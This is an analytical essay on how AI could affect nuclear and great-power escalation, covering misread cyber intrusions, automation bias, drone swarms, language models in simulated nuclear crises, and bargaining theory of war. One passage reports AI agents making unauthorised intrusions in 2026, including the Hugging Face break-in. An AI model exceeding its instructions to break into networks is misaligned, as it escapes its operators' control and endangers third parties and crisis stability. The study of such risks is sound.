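Suppose the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan. Months earlier, American hackers entered China's early-warning network to watch for signs that China was preparing its nuclear forces. They have no orders to damage anything. On the fifth day of the crisis, Chinese technicians find the hackers' code.

For this discovery to end in Chinese nuclear use, officials in Beijing would have to reach five wrong conclusions.

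1. The code is there to prepare an attack, when it is there to spy.
2. An attack through it would leave China unable to retaliate, although China has other sensors and other ways to send orders.
3. The attack is coming soon, although states often keep such access for years in case they need it.
4. The attack would open a strike on China's nuclear forces, when the same network would be worth attacking to win a conventional battle.
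5. Using nuclear weapons first would serve China better than removing the code, moving missile launchers out of their garrisons or calling Washington.

If a third country had planted the code, Chinese officials would also have to make a mistake in attribution, the process of identifying who is responsible for an intrusion.

The code's purpose is probably the easiest thing to misjudge. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, explain that most powerful cyberattacks require long reconnaissance inside the target's network, which looks much like spying. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had studied the electricity companies' systems at length and may have started out only to gather intelligence. Defenders have some clues to an intruder's purpose, such as the code's location. Code in a power station's controls is more likely to be for sabotage than code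 in a ministry's email. But Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that even if defenders prove that the code can only spy, the intruder could use the same flaw to bring in more harmful code until the defenders find and repair the flaw.

Officials could also overestimate what an attack would do. Acton considers a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down an opponent's nuclear command fanciful, because a state with enough time could find ways to send orders without the damaged computers. He thinks a cyberattack would be a "pause button" at best. But an hour's pause could be enough if missiles arrived during it. Two Chinese scholars cited by Acton say that Chinese analysts are well aware their command systems might be open to intruders. Russian experts disagree in public about their own systems. Some say the systems are isolated and probably safe from hackers, while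 another calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new non-nuclear threat.

The more common such spying is when no attack is planned, the less the discovery should alarm Chinese leaders. Suppose they put the chance of an American attack at 10 per cent before they find the code. They think American hackers would be in the network 90 per cent of the time if an attack were planned, and 60 per cent of the time if not. The discovery should then raise their estimate only to about 14 per cent. If they instead put the second figure at 10 per cent, their estimate should rise to 50 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent at which striking first became the better choice in the earlier example of two states with vulnerable missiles.

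The timing of a discovery can also mislead. Buchanan and Cunningham expect defenders to find more intruders in a crisis because they search harder. A Chinese official might therefore think American hacking had suddenly increased, when Chinese defenders were only searching more.

Deciding to use nuclear weapons is the least plausible of the five mistakes, because so many safer responses are available. But the mistakes are not independent, since leaders who have already decided that an attack is being prepared would probably interpret everything else as more threatening. Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. If each mistake had a one in five chance and they were independent, all five would happen in one of every 3,125 discoveries. If misreading the code's purpose raised the chance of each of the other four to one in two, all five would happen in one of every 80.

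A smaller response could also be dangerous. Acton thinks a frightened state might issue nuclear threats or move its launchers, either of which would make nuclear use more likely later in the crisis. In the example, American satellites would detect the launchers leaving their garrisons, and American officials would then have to judge whether China was protecting them or preparing to fire.

The United States could make a related mistake, although it did not fear losing its whole deterrent when Acton wrote in 2020. If it wrongly believed that Russia was hacking its early-warning system, it might conclude that Russia was preparing a nuclear attack and wanted to weaken American missile defences, which use the system's data. Acton calls this a "misinterpreted warning". American policy at the time explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

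A state could wrongly conclude that its command system was under cyberattack even if it found no malicious code. Acton argues that because good hackers leave few traces, a state that believes its rival is highly skilled could rationally suspect an attack without evidence of one. If an old computer failed during a crisis, its operators might blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. A false warning of a missile attack is disproved when no missiles land, but it is much harder to prove that nobody has broken into a network.

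### What AI changes

AI could lead to more intrusions being discovered by allowing a state to run more of them at once. If each intrusion has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered during a crisis, the chance of at least one discovery is about 10 per cent with two intrusions and 87 per cent with 40. But if intrusions for spying became that common, each discovery would be weaker evidence that an attack was coming. Leaders who understood how common such intrusions were might therefore be less alarmed by each discovery.

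AI could shorten the time needed to prepare a cyberattack on a nuclear command system. Buchanan and Cunningham wrote that a state that began preparing a complex attack after a crisis had started would almost certainly be too late. AI models have taken over a well-defended test network in about 15 hours, which suggests that this may not remain true, although nobody has shown that they could do the same to a nuclear network. If preparation takes days or hours, defenders who find an intruder have less time to work out whether it is only spying before it could attack. Faster preparation could also have a benefit, because a state that could get in quickly when it needed to would have less reason to keep hidden code in its rivals' networks for years.

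AI may also make attribution harder. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as reused code, working hours and characteristic mistakes. An AI agent can write new tools for each target and work at any hour, and several states could run the same freely available model. Acton worried in 2020 that a state might blame its opponent for a third party's operation, and AI could give more third parties the skill to carry one out. But when hackers use a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have records of what they did, as Anthropic did for the group that used Claude.

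The Hugging Face break-in was one of several unauthorised intrusions by AI agents that laboratories disclosed in 2026. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military supplier's network during a crisis, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the software had acted alone, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing. Washington might not know about the agent, in which case an American president could deny the intrusion in good faith while Chinese officials had proof of it. Even if Beijing accepted that nobody had ordered the intrusion, it would still have to worry about who could now use the access.

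An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions is much more likely to end up in a supplier's office network than in an isolated launch system. Acton describes an older form of the same danger, in which malicious code meant for conventional forces accidentally spreads to nuclear-related computers. The entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems makes both kinds of accident more serious, because an intruder with a purely conventional target may already be in a system that also carries nuclear warnings.

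AI can help defenders with several of these problems. It could analyse unfamiliar code faster, so that defenders learn its purpose sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts the search for software flaws among the less risky uses of AI in nuclear systems. Repairing those flaws reduces the number of intrusions that a state might misread.

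### Evidence of restraint

Most research on actual cyber conflict is reassuring. Schneider reviews studies of large numbers of incidents, hacking during conventional wars, war games and survey experiments, which suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. Players in war games have tended not to answer cyberattacks with force. In survey experiments published in 2019, Schneider and Sarah Kreps examined whether cyberattacks lie behind a "firebreak", a line between kinds of conflict that people are reluctant to cross. They concluded that cyberattacks may not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of state power, so people's reactions may depend on the means of attack as well as the damage.

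Scholars have offered other explanations for this restraint, besides the small and reversible effects of most cyberattacks. Access is hard to gain and keep, which makes hacking a clumsy way to coerce another government. Rivals may also depend on some of the same networks, so damage to one side harms the other.

In February 2024 American security agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis or war. China denied responsibility. The United States removed malicious code from hijacked routers and published advice on finding the intruders, but it did not respond with armed force.

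Volt Typhoon shows that a government can conclude a rival is preparing an attack and still not use force. In the imagined crisis, that would mean stopping after the first of the five conclusions. But American officials had months to investigate, no war seemed about to begin, and the known targets were mainly civilian services. Losing water or power would not stop the United States from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

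Reported American cyber operations against North Korean missiles under President Obama came closer to nuclear forces. According to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, they targeted the missiles' command and guidance systems around the time of test launches. These operations did not lead to war either, but a failed test is far less threatening than losing command of missiles that are ready to fire, and North Korea could not easily have known which failures hackers had caused.

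Buchanan and Cunningham doubt that such evidence carries over to a crisis between great powers. When they wrote in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s, and surveys and simulations with American participants could not easily reproduce one. American policy recognised that a rival might mistake spying for preparation for an attack. The Chinese writings they examined acknowledged that preparation and attack are hard to tell apart but did not discuss how this might lead to escalation. The two countries had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that the risk of escalation could not be dismissed, but accepted that their evidence could also support the opposite view.

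### A game about hacked nuclear forces

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the closest experimental test, a war game that 580 people played between 2018 and 2020. The players included students, naval officers, officials and nuclear experts. In teams of four to six, they acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong rival had seized one of its regions. Some teams learned that they could hack the rival's nuclear command, some that the rival could hack theirs, some both and some neither. The hack was deliberately extreme, in that it would probably work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

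The teams played two scenarios. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder one. In the more severe one, the rival invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Teams that were vulnerable but could not hack the rival still did not use nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because their own weapons might not work. Of the teams that could hack the rival, 21 per cent of those with no vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those with one. That is only eight or nine teams, but if the ability to hack had made no difference, the chance that all of them would have had it is well under 1 per cent.

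In the game, teams' confidence that they could hack their rival was more dangerous than their fear of being hacked. That fear did not lead directly to a first strike, unlike in the imagined case. Nineteen teams planned to combine a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command with other attacks on its nuclear forces, such as air strikes. Better AI could make attackers more confident, since a commander whose model has broken into every practice network might expect it to break into a real one.

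Vulnerability still led some teams to take dangerous precautions. They gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, so that a hacker could not prevent it. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on nuclear command succeeded, even if nothing else was attacked. Acton had warned that states might delegate launch authority in this way, and that a commander could then mistake a local communications failure for an attack.

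The game left out the central difficulty of the Taiwan example, which is deciding whether code in a network is there to spy or to attack. Vulnerable teams never had to make that judgement because they learned from an intelligence report what the rival could do. The players also faced no real danger, most were American, and no opponent responded to their moves. Their caution is encouraging, but a leader who found an unexplained intruder while missiles were on alert would be under much greater pressure.

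In the game's severe scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that could hack their rival and had no weakness of their own attacked the rival's nuclear command, as did 92 per cent of the teams that could hack their rival but were themselves vulnerable. Many players considered this less escalatory than an air strike. A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command may misjudge the intruder's purpose, but it can't safely assume that a rival with such access would not use it.

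## Faster decisions and machines that react to machines

A leader who learns of an intruder in a nuclear network, or of missiles on a radar screen, needs time to find out what is happening. Writers on military AI often warn that faster machines will take that time away, but "speed" covers three separate dangers. Decision-time compression leaves leaders with fewer minutes to decide. Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output over better evidence, and it can mislead even people who have plenty of time. Machine-on-machine escalation happens when two automated forces respond to each other before anyone can intervene. A remedy for one danger may not work against another. For example, giving a president ten more minutes to decide would not stop two drone swarms that can destroy each other within a minute.

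### How much time leaders have

A missile's flight time limits how long a leader has to decide on a response, and AI does not shorten that flight time. Suppose a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the state under attack needs six minutes to detect it and assess the warning, four to reach its leader, and five to send out orders and launch. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and takes ten minutes, the leader has no time to decide, whether or not either side uses AI.

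The state could use AI to recover some of that time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect systems with more autonomy to save time, improve reliability and reduce accidents if states use them properly. If software cut detection and assessment from six minutes to two, the leader facing the 30-minute missile would have 19 minutes, but the leader facing the ten-minute missile would still be a minute short.

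It also matters whose work the software speeds up. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Faster staff work gives a president longer to think, but that benefit disappears if the president is also expected to decide faster.

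AI is more likely to shorten the time for decisions in a conventional war, because software can find targets and assign weapons to them in seconds. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied when this speed would tempt states to give up control. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an outline of a talk on the theme of his 2019 article, highlights the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. These are connected because a person who has to approve each shot slows the weapon down. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat.

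A government that hopes to win quickly has a reason to delegate battlefield decisions to machines. One that fears losing quickly may also loosen its control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes leaders who expect to lose too fast to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. They might prepare to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to launch without their further approval.

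Competition with rivals can also tempt states to hand more decisions to machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as electronic warfare. He conceded that this might have to change if a competitor proved "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

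Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that fast conventional wars would lead to nuclear ones. States already plan for making nuclear decisions during a conventional defeat, under stress and with little time. A country could lose a fleet in an afternoon and still have its missile submarines, so it would not have to make a nuclear decision that day. This is less reassuring if the attack also damaged command systems that the submarines depend on.

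### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction, and he was right. The system had shown only five missiles, and Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve many more.

Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. "Easily" may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would have had to make the same mistake. But a report of an attack would have left them only minutes to discover the error.

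Petrov's check worked because he used information that Oko lacked. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and an officer who dismisses it will almost always be right. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100. The same alarm would then be real about nine times in ten.

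In a crisis the officer therefore needs a second source of evidence. If ground radar would detect 99 per cent of real attacks but detects nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. But the radar cannot detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon, and a leader who has to act before then has only the 91 per cent estimate.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) notes that both superpowers received false warnings many times. The causes included training tapes accidentally fed into a warning system and sunlight reflected off clouds. Each time, people had enough time to double-check and find the error before any missiles could have arrived.

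None of these checks requires a person. Engineers could program a warning system to wait for radar confirmation and to take into account how unlikely an attack is. Better image recognition might also identify sunlight on clouds correctly, which would prevent the false alarm in the first place. This is the strongest case for using AI in early warning, and such a system would reduce the risk of war if it worked.

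It is hard to know whether early-warning software works. Horowitz points out that developers have no large set of data from real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train the software on simulated ones. Test launches show what a single missile's exhaust looks like, but not what a mass attack would look like from orbit, or every natural event that might resemble one. A rival could also hack or deceive the software. If a government trusted it enough to remove the watch officers, nobody would be there to recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did.

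### When people trust the machine too much

An officer supervising an automated system can still fail to catch its errors. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which some people had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task and others had none. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. American Patriot crews made a similar mistake in the 2003 Iraq war, when they shot down friendly aircraft after trusting too much in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

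Automation bias can cancel out much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose that a warning system gives ten false alarms in a decade and the officers on duty catch nine of them, so one gets through. An improved system gives only one false alarm in a decade, but the officers have hardly ever seen it fail, so they would catch that error only one time in ten. An average of 0.9 false alarms per decade would then get through, almost as many as before.

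Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early on, when people expect more of a new technology than it can deliver. Accidents and disappointments may then produce what he calls a trust gap, in which people trust the technology less than they should. That is risky too, because an officer who has stopped trusting the software might ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. With experience, trust should come to match what the technology can do. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI were more inclined to be overconfident in it, so training could speed up this adjustment. But early-warning crews almost never see a real attack, so they may have little experience to learn from.

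### Two automated forces in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer argue that fighting between rival swarms could be over before an officer can look at the screen. Training officers to question the screen would not help in that case. A weapon that waits for a person to decide tends to lose to one that does not, because the radio link can add seconds and human thought can add minutes. Armed forces therefore have a reason to let software decide when to fire.

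In a crisis, two opposing drone swarms might patrol close to each other, with software that evades or counter-attacks within a fraction of a second at any sign of attack. One swarm's software could mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame and open fire. The other would fire back, starting a battle that neither government had chosen. Neither side could rehearse the encounter properly beforehand, because it would not have the other's software.

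Altmann and Sauer's evidence that interacting algorithms can escalate out of control comes from commerce. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other. Suppose one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more. Each round raises the price by about 24 per cent, so a $100 book passes $23 million in about 58 rounds, even though neither program has malfunctioned and either would be harmless on its own.

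The same arithmetic applies to two swarms. Suppose swarm A fires ten shots by mistake, and each swarm fires a fixed number of shots in response to each one from the other.

| A's shots for each shot from B | B's shots for each shot from A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | More than 1,100 shots in the first ten volleys, and still growing |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | About 60 shots in all |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | About 20 shots in all |

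The exchange dies out if the product of the two ratios is less than 1. One side can therefore prevent a runaway exchange by itself if its software is restrained enough. But it cannot know how much restraint is enough, because the rival's ratio is secret. It will also worry that restraint could lose it the battle if the attack is real.

The other commercial example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far, stopped the fall. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that this remedy depends on an authority that can impose shared rules. An exchange can halt every trader at once, so nobody loses by stopping, but two hostile forces have no shared authority to halt them both. Each could program its drones to cease fire after a certain number of shots until a person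 renews the order, but a drone that keeps firing may destroy one that has stopped. Exchanges also improved their circuit breakers after 2010 and still get practice from small crashes, whereas armed forces would have few chances to learn from clashes between swarms.

In other respects the comparison with markets overstates the danger. Trading programs trade all day, while armed forces normally order their weapons not to fire. Drones also run out of ammunition, so a runaway exchange between two swarms would probably end with both ruined. The exchange would become a war only if other automated weapons responded to the same alarm or if leaders chose to retaliate. Retaliation would still be a human decision, though leaders might make it in a hurry and with a poor idea of who fired first.

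The outcome would be much worse if the swarms were near nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer suggest that small drones could attack antennas, sensors and air intakes, and that the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. They accept that machine-on-machine escalation would not arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons. So far the evidence for such escalation is an argument and two examples from commerce, and the swarms that armed forces have tested are too small and too closely supervised to show whether it would happen.

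### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate dangerously depends mainly on its second-strike capability. Leaders who are confident they could retaliate after an attack have little to gain from an unreliable system that saves a few minutes. But if they doubt they could retaliate, they may see a machine that launches when they cannot as their best hope of deterring an attack.

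Some evidence fits the idea that countries with smaller nuclear forces are more willing to automate their use. North Korea, which has a small arsenal, stated in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The United States, which has a large submarine force, chose to keep crews on its nuclear-capable B-21 bomber. The general in charge of the air force's nuclear forces said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop".

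Russia fits the thesis less easily, because it is developing the nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon even though its arsenal is large and hard to destroy. During the Cold War the Soviet Union also built Perimeter. By most accounts, if this system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send the order by rocket. The Soviet Union may have been confident its missiles would survive but afraid of losing the leaders who could order their use. Horowitz explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons by its weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but counting conventional weakness makes the thesis harder to test, because nearly every state feels weak in some respect.

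Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their own officers might also prefer machines that cannot disobey. Governments may also automate to strengthen their threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible in some ways because people had less control over them.

Horowitz himself says the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. If his thesis is right, AI that tracks truck-mounted missiles or improves missile defence could lead a worried rival to automate its warning or launch systems, which would leave fewer people to catch the next false alarm.

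### How people respond to drones

A clash involving drones may be easier to contain because nobody has died. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Altmann and Sauer cite other war games as confirmation that uncrewed systems make leaders readier to use force. If drones tripled the number of shoot-downs and each was a third as likely to lead to retaliation, the overall risk of retaliation would stay the same. With different numbers the risk could rise or fall, and nobody has measured both effects together.

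A study by the Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist asked whether it matters if attacking drones use AI. In a closed workshop in Washington, policy specialists and academics considered an imaginary saturation attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory each seemed. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports that they most favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO.

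Kunertova concludes that the target, the damage and the casualties matter to escalation, and that the presence of AI does not by itself make nuclear use more likely. This finding is sensible, but a workshop is limited evidence for it, because the participants judged NATO's options in calm conditions and faced no opponent. Russian officials might rank the same responses differently.

The study still finds that AI leaves more room for human error. Commanders may have to decide faster using noisier data, and may be unable to tell whether an AI system has failed or an enemy has interfered with it. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate some command authority in advance for situations where time is short, to avoid both paralysis and escalation. Delegating authority in advance could save lives in air defence, but doing so for nuclear weapons is one of the dangers that Horowitz describes.

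### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also starting to use language models as advisers. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Researchers have therefore begun to test what such models recommend in a crisis.

In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, but responded little to differences between opponents. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

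Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, had three more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, giving 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

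Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games it played. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an option so extreme that it left little margin for an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

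GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. A deadline meant that a losing side knew when its defeat would become final, but it did not give the model less time to think. This is closer to the quick defeat Horowitz fears than to a president having ten minutes to decide. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made a compromise look like losing.

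*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave up this realism in exchange for many more repetitions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five choices: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

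The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers about escalation, but chose to threaten their use much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average across models was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because it may partly reflect real differences in the countries' policies.

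The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and three officers each ask it the same question, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. That officer might take it for the model's settled answer, when asking again would probably have produced a milder one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

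These results are good evidence that a military should not rely on a single answer from a language model, and should test any advice tool in the form its staff will use. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, because the benchmark used multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison, and Payne's games involved no people. An advice tool affects a decision only through the person who reads its advice, so the most useful experiment would compare officials who have such a tool with officials who do not. Skitka's work suggests that some would follow bad advice, although her participants were not making decisions about war.

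The tests provide very little evidence about narrow systems. A swarm's targeting software identifies objects such as radars and assigns drones to attack them. It can fail by mistaking one object for another or by firing when it should wait, and how often a language model threatens nuclear war in a written scenario does not help predict either error. To study machine-on-machine escalation, researchers would have to run two separately designed swarm programs against each other thousands of times, with false signals added, and count how often the shooting spread.

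## Why new capabilities might lead major powers to fight

A government can feel threatened by a rival's weapons for decades without going to war over them. Fighting is costly even for the winner, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement close to that result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail to reach one. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff about them. The other is that neither side can be sure its rival will keep its word later.

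Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would leave each side 0.05 worse off, so A can expect 0.55 from a war and B can expect 0.35. Any deal that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, calls this the bargaining range and expects war to become more likely as it narrows. A new military capability can therefore lead to war by narrowing the range, or by making it harder to reach or keep a deal within it.

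### When attacking gets easier

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Because of this security dilemma, two states that want only to be secure can end up in a dangerous competition. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Much military AI doesn't meet the second condition, because the same systems can be used for both purposes. Software that finds flaws for programmers to patch can also find them for an attacker, and drones that can guard a coast can also attack one.

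*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) lists ten ways easy conquest makes war more likely. Some work through fear. States whose borders are hard to defend want more territory as a buffer, resist every gain by a rival, and build more weapons. They also keep more secrets and trust agreements less, so disputes go unsettled.

Easy conquest also makes a surprise attack more rewarding. Suppose a state is outnumbered two to one, but a surprise attack would leave it outnumbering its opponent two to one. If conquest requires three times the defender's forces, the attack achieves little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If conquest requires only one and a half times as many, the attack decides the war. Van Evera adds that leaders who wrongly believe conquest is easy will behave in the same dangerous ways, and his case studies suggest that beliefs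 about how easy conquest is have even larger effects than how easy it actually is.

His theory is about taking and holding territory, which limits how far it applies to AI. Cyberattacks and submarine-tracking systems can't occupy a province. He also thinks nuclear weapons have given defence an overwhelming advantage. On his account, AI matters most among the United States, Russia and China if it puts nuclear retaliation in doubt, or if leaders think it does.

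Fearon replies that an advantage for attack can also make leaders more cautious, because it makes war a bigger gamble. A war usually ends in stalemate or a small change to the border when defence is strong, but is more likely to end in total victory or total defeat when attack is strong, so a leader who loses may lose the whole country.

Suppose two sides have an even chance of winning a war over some territory, and their cautious leaders value any share of it at the square root of that share. Half the territory is then worth 0.71 to them, while an even chance of getting all or nothing is worth only 0.5. If defence is strong, so that the winner ends up with 60 per cent and the loser with 40, going to war is worth as much to each side as a certain 49.5 per cent. If they ignore the damage war would do, they will accept almost nothing but an equal split. If attack is strong and the winner takes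 everything, going to war is worth only as much as a certain 25 per cent, so both sides will prefer any deal that gives each of them more than a quarter.

European history gives Fearon some support. Between 1648 and 1789, wars were frequent and long, with few decisive battles, which he takes as a sign that defence was dominant. Between 1815 and 1914, wars were rarer, shorter and more decisive. But he calls the overall record mixed, because distance and nuclear weapons both favour defence, and states that are far apart or have nuclear weapons have fought each other less.

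Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but says there are very few historical examples of policymakers arguing for caution because attack was easy. This weakens Fearon's case but doesn't refute it, since leaders may be cautious without writing down why. The peaceful nineteenth century is hard to draw conclusions from too, because governments that remembered Napoleon were also working harder at diplomacy.

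Both effects could apply to a disarming strike, but at different times. In peacetime, a president considering one is comparing peace with a gamble in which the country might lose its cities, so the caution Fearon describes should be strong. In a severe crisis, the same president may think war is coming anyway, so the advantage of striking first counts for much more.

### When fighting gets cheaper

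A technology that helps attackers and defenders equally can still make war more likely if it lowers the cost of war for both. Fearon's examples are better medicine for wounded soldiers, easier borrowing and effective defences against ballistic missiles. If drones cut the cost of war in the first numerical example from 0.05 to 0.02 for each side, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.55–0.65 to 0.58–0.62. A small error about who would win is then enough to make the two sides miss that range.

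Gartzke (2014), a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, expects that if machines reduce deaths in war, it will become "more frequent but also less informative". Each side normally learns from fighting how strong and determined the other is, which helps them agree on terms. A government that fights on after losing 500 drones has shown much less determination than one that fights on after losing 500 soldiers. Gartzke also expects armed forces to target civilians more when there are fewer soldiers to kill, which would raise the death toll again.

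Cheap drones could also let major powers compete without going to war. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that drones can limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. Players in the study retaliated less for lost drones than for lost crewed aircraft. If so, China and the United States might shoot down each other's drones over the South China Sea for years, much as they already spy on each other's computers. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues instead that cheap drones, used with tanks and artillery, tempt governments to seize territory and reopen frozen conflicts.

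Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones and still lost a great many soldiers, which suggests that drones don't keep casualties low when capable armies fight. Drones probably reduce casualties most in small clashes far from land, where there may be no people nearby to kill.

### Fighting now to avoid a worse war later

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose B is building a drone industry that A can't match, so A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 to 0.4 within a few years. Each side would still lose 0.05 by fighting.

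| | A's chance of winning | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | The most B would let A have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Later | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If A fights now, it can expect 0.55. If it waits, the best it can hope for is a deal worth 0.45, because by then B could do better by fighting than by offering more. A therefore prefers to fight now. In general, a declining state prefers war when

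*p*(now) − *p*(later) > *c*(A) + *c*(B),

where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is what war costs each side. Here the shift of 0.2 is greater than the joint cost of 0.1.

The war is wasteful, because B would promise A a permanent share of 0.6 to avoid it. That would leave B with 0.4, which is more than the 0.35 it can expect from a war now. But nobody can force B to keep the promise once B is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it, rather than the change in power itself, causes preventive war between rational states. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks, where neither side can commit not to use the advantage of striking first.

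The example leaves out some ways to avoid war. B could compensate A in advance, for instance by handing over territory that B could not easily take back. A also has less to gain from fighting at the start if the shift is slow. If it takes 20 years, A has favourable terms for most of that time.

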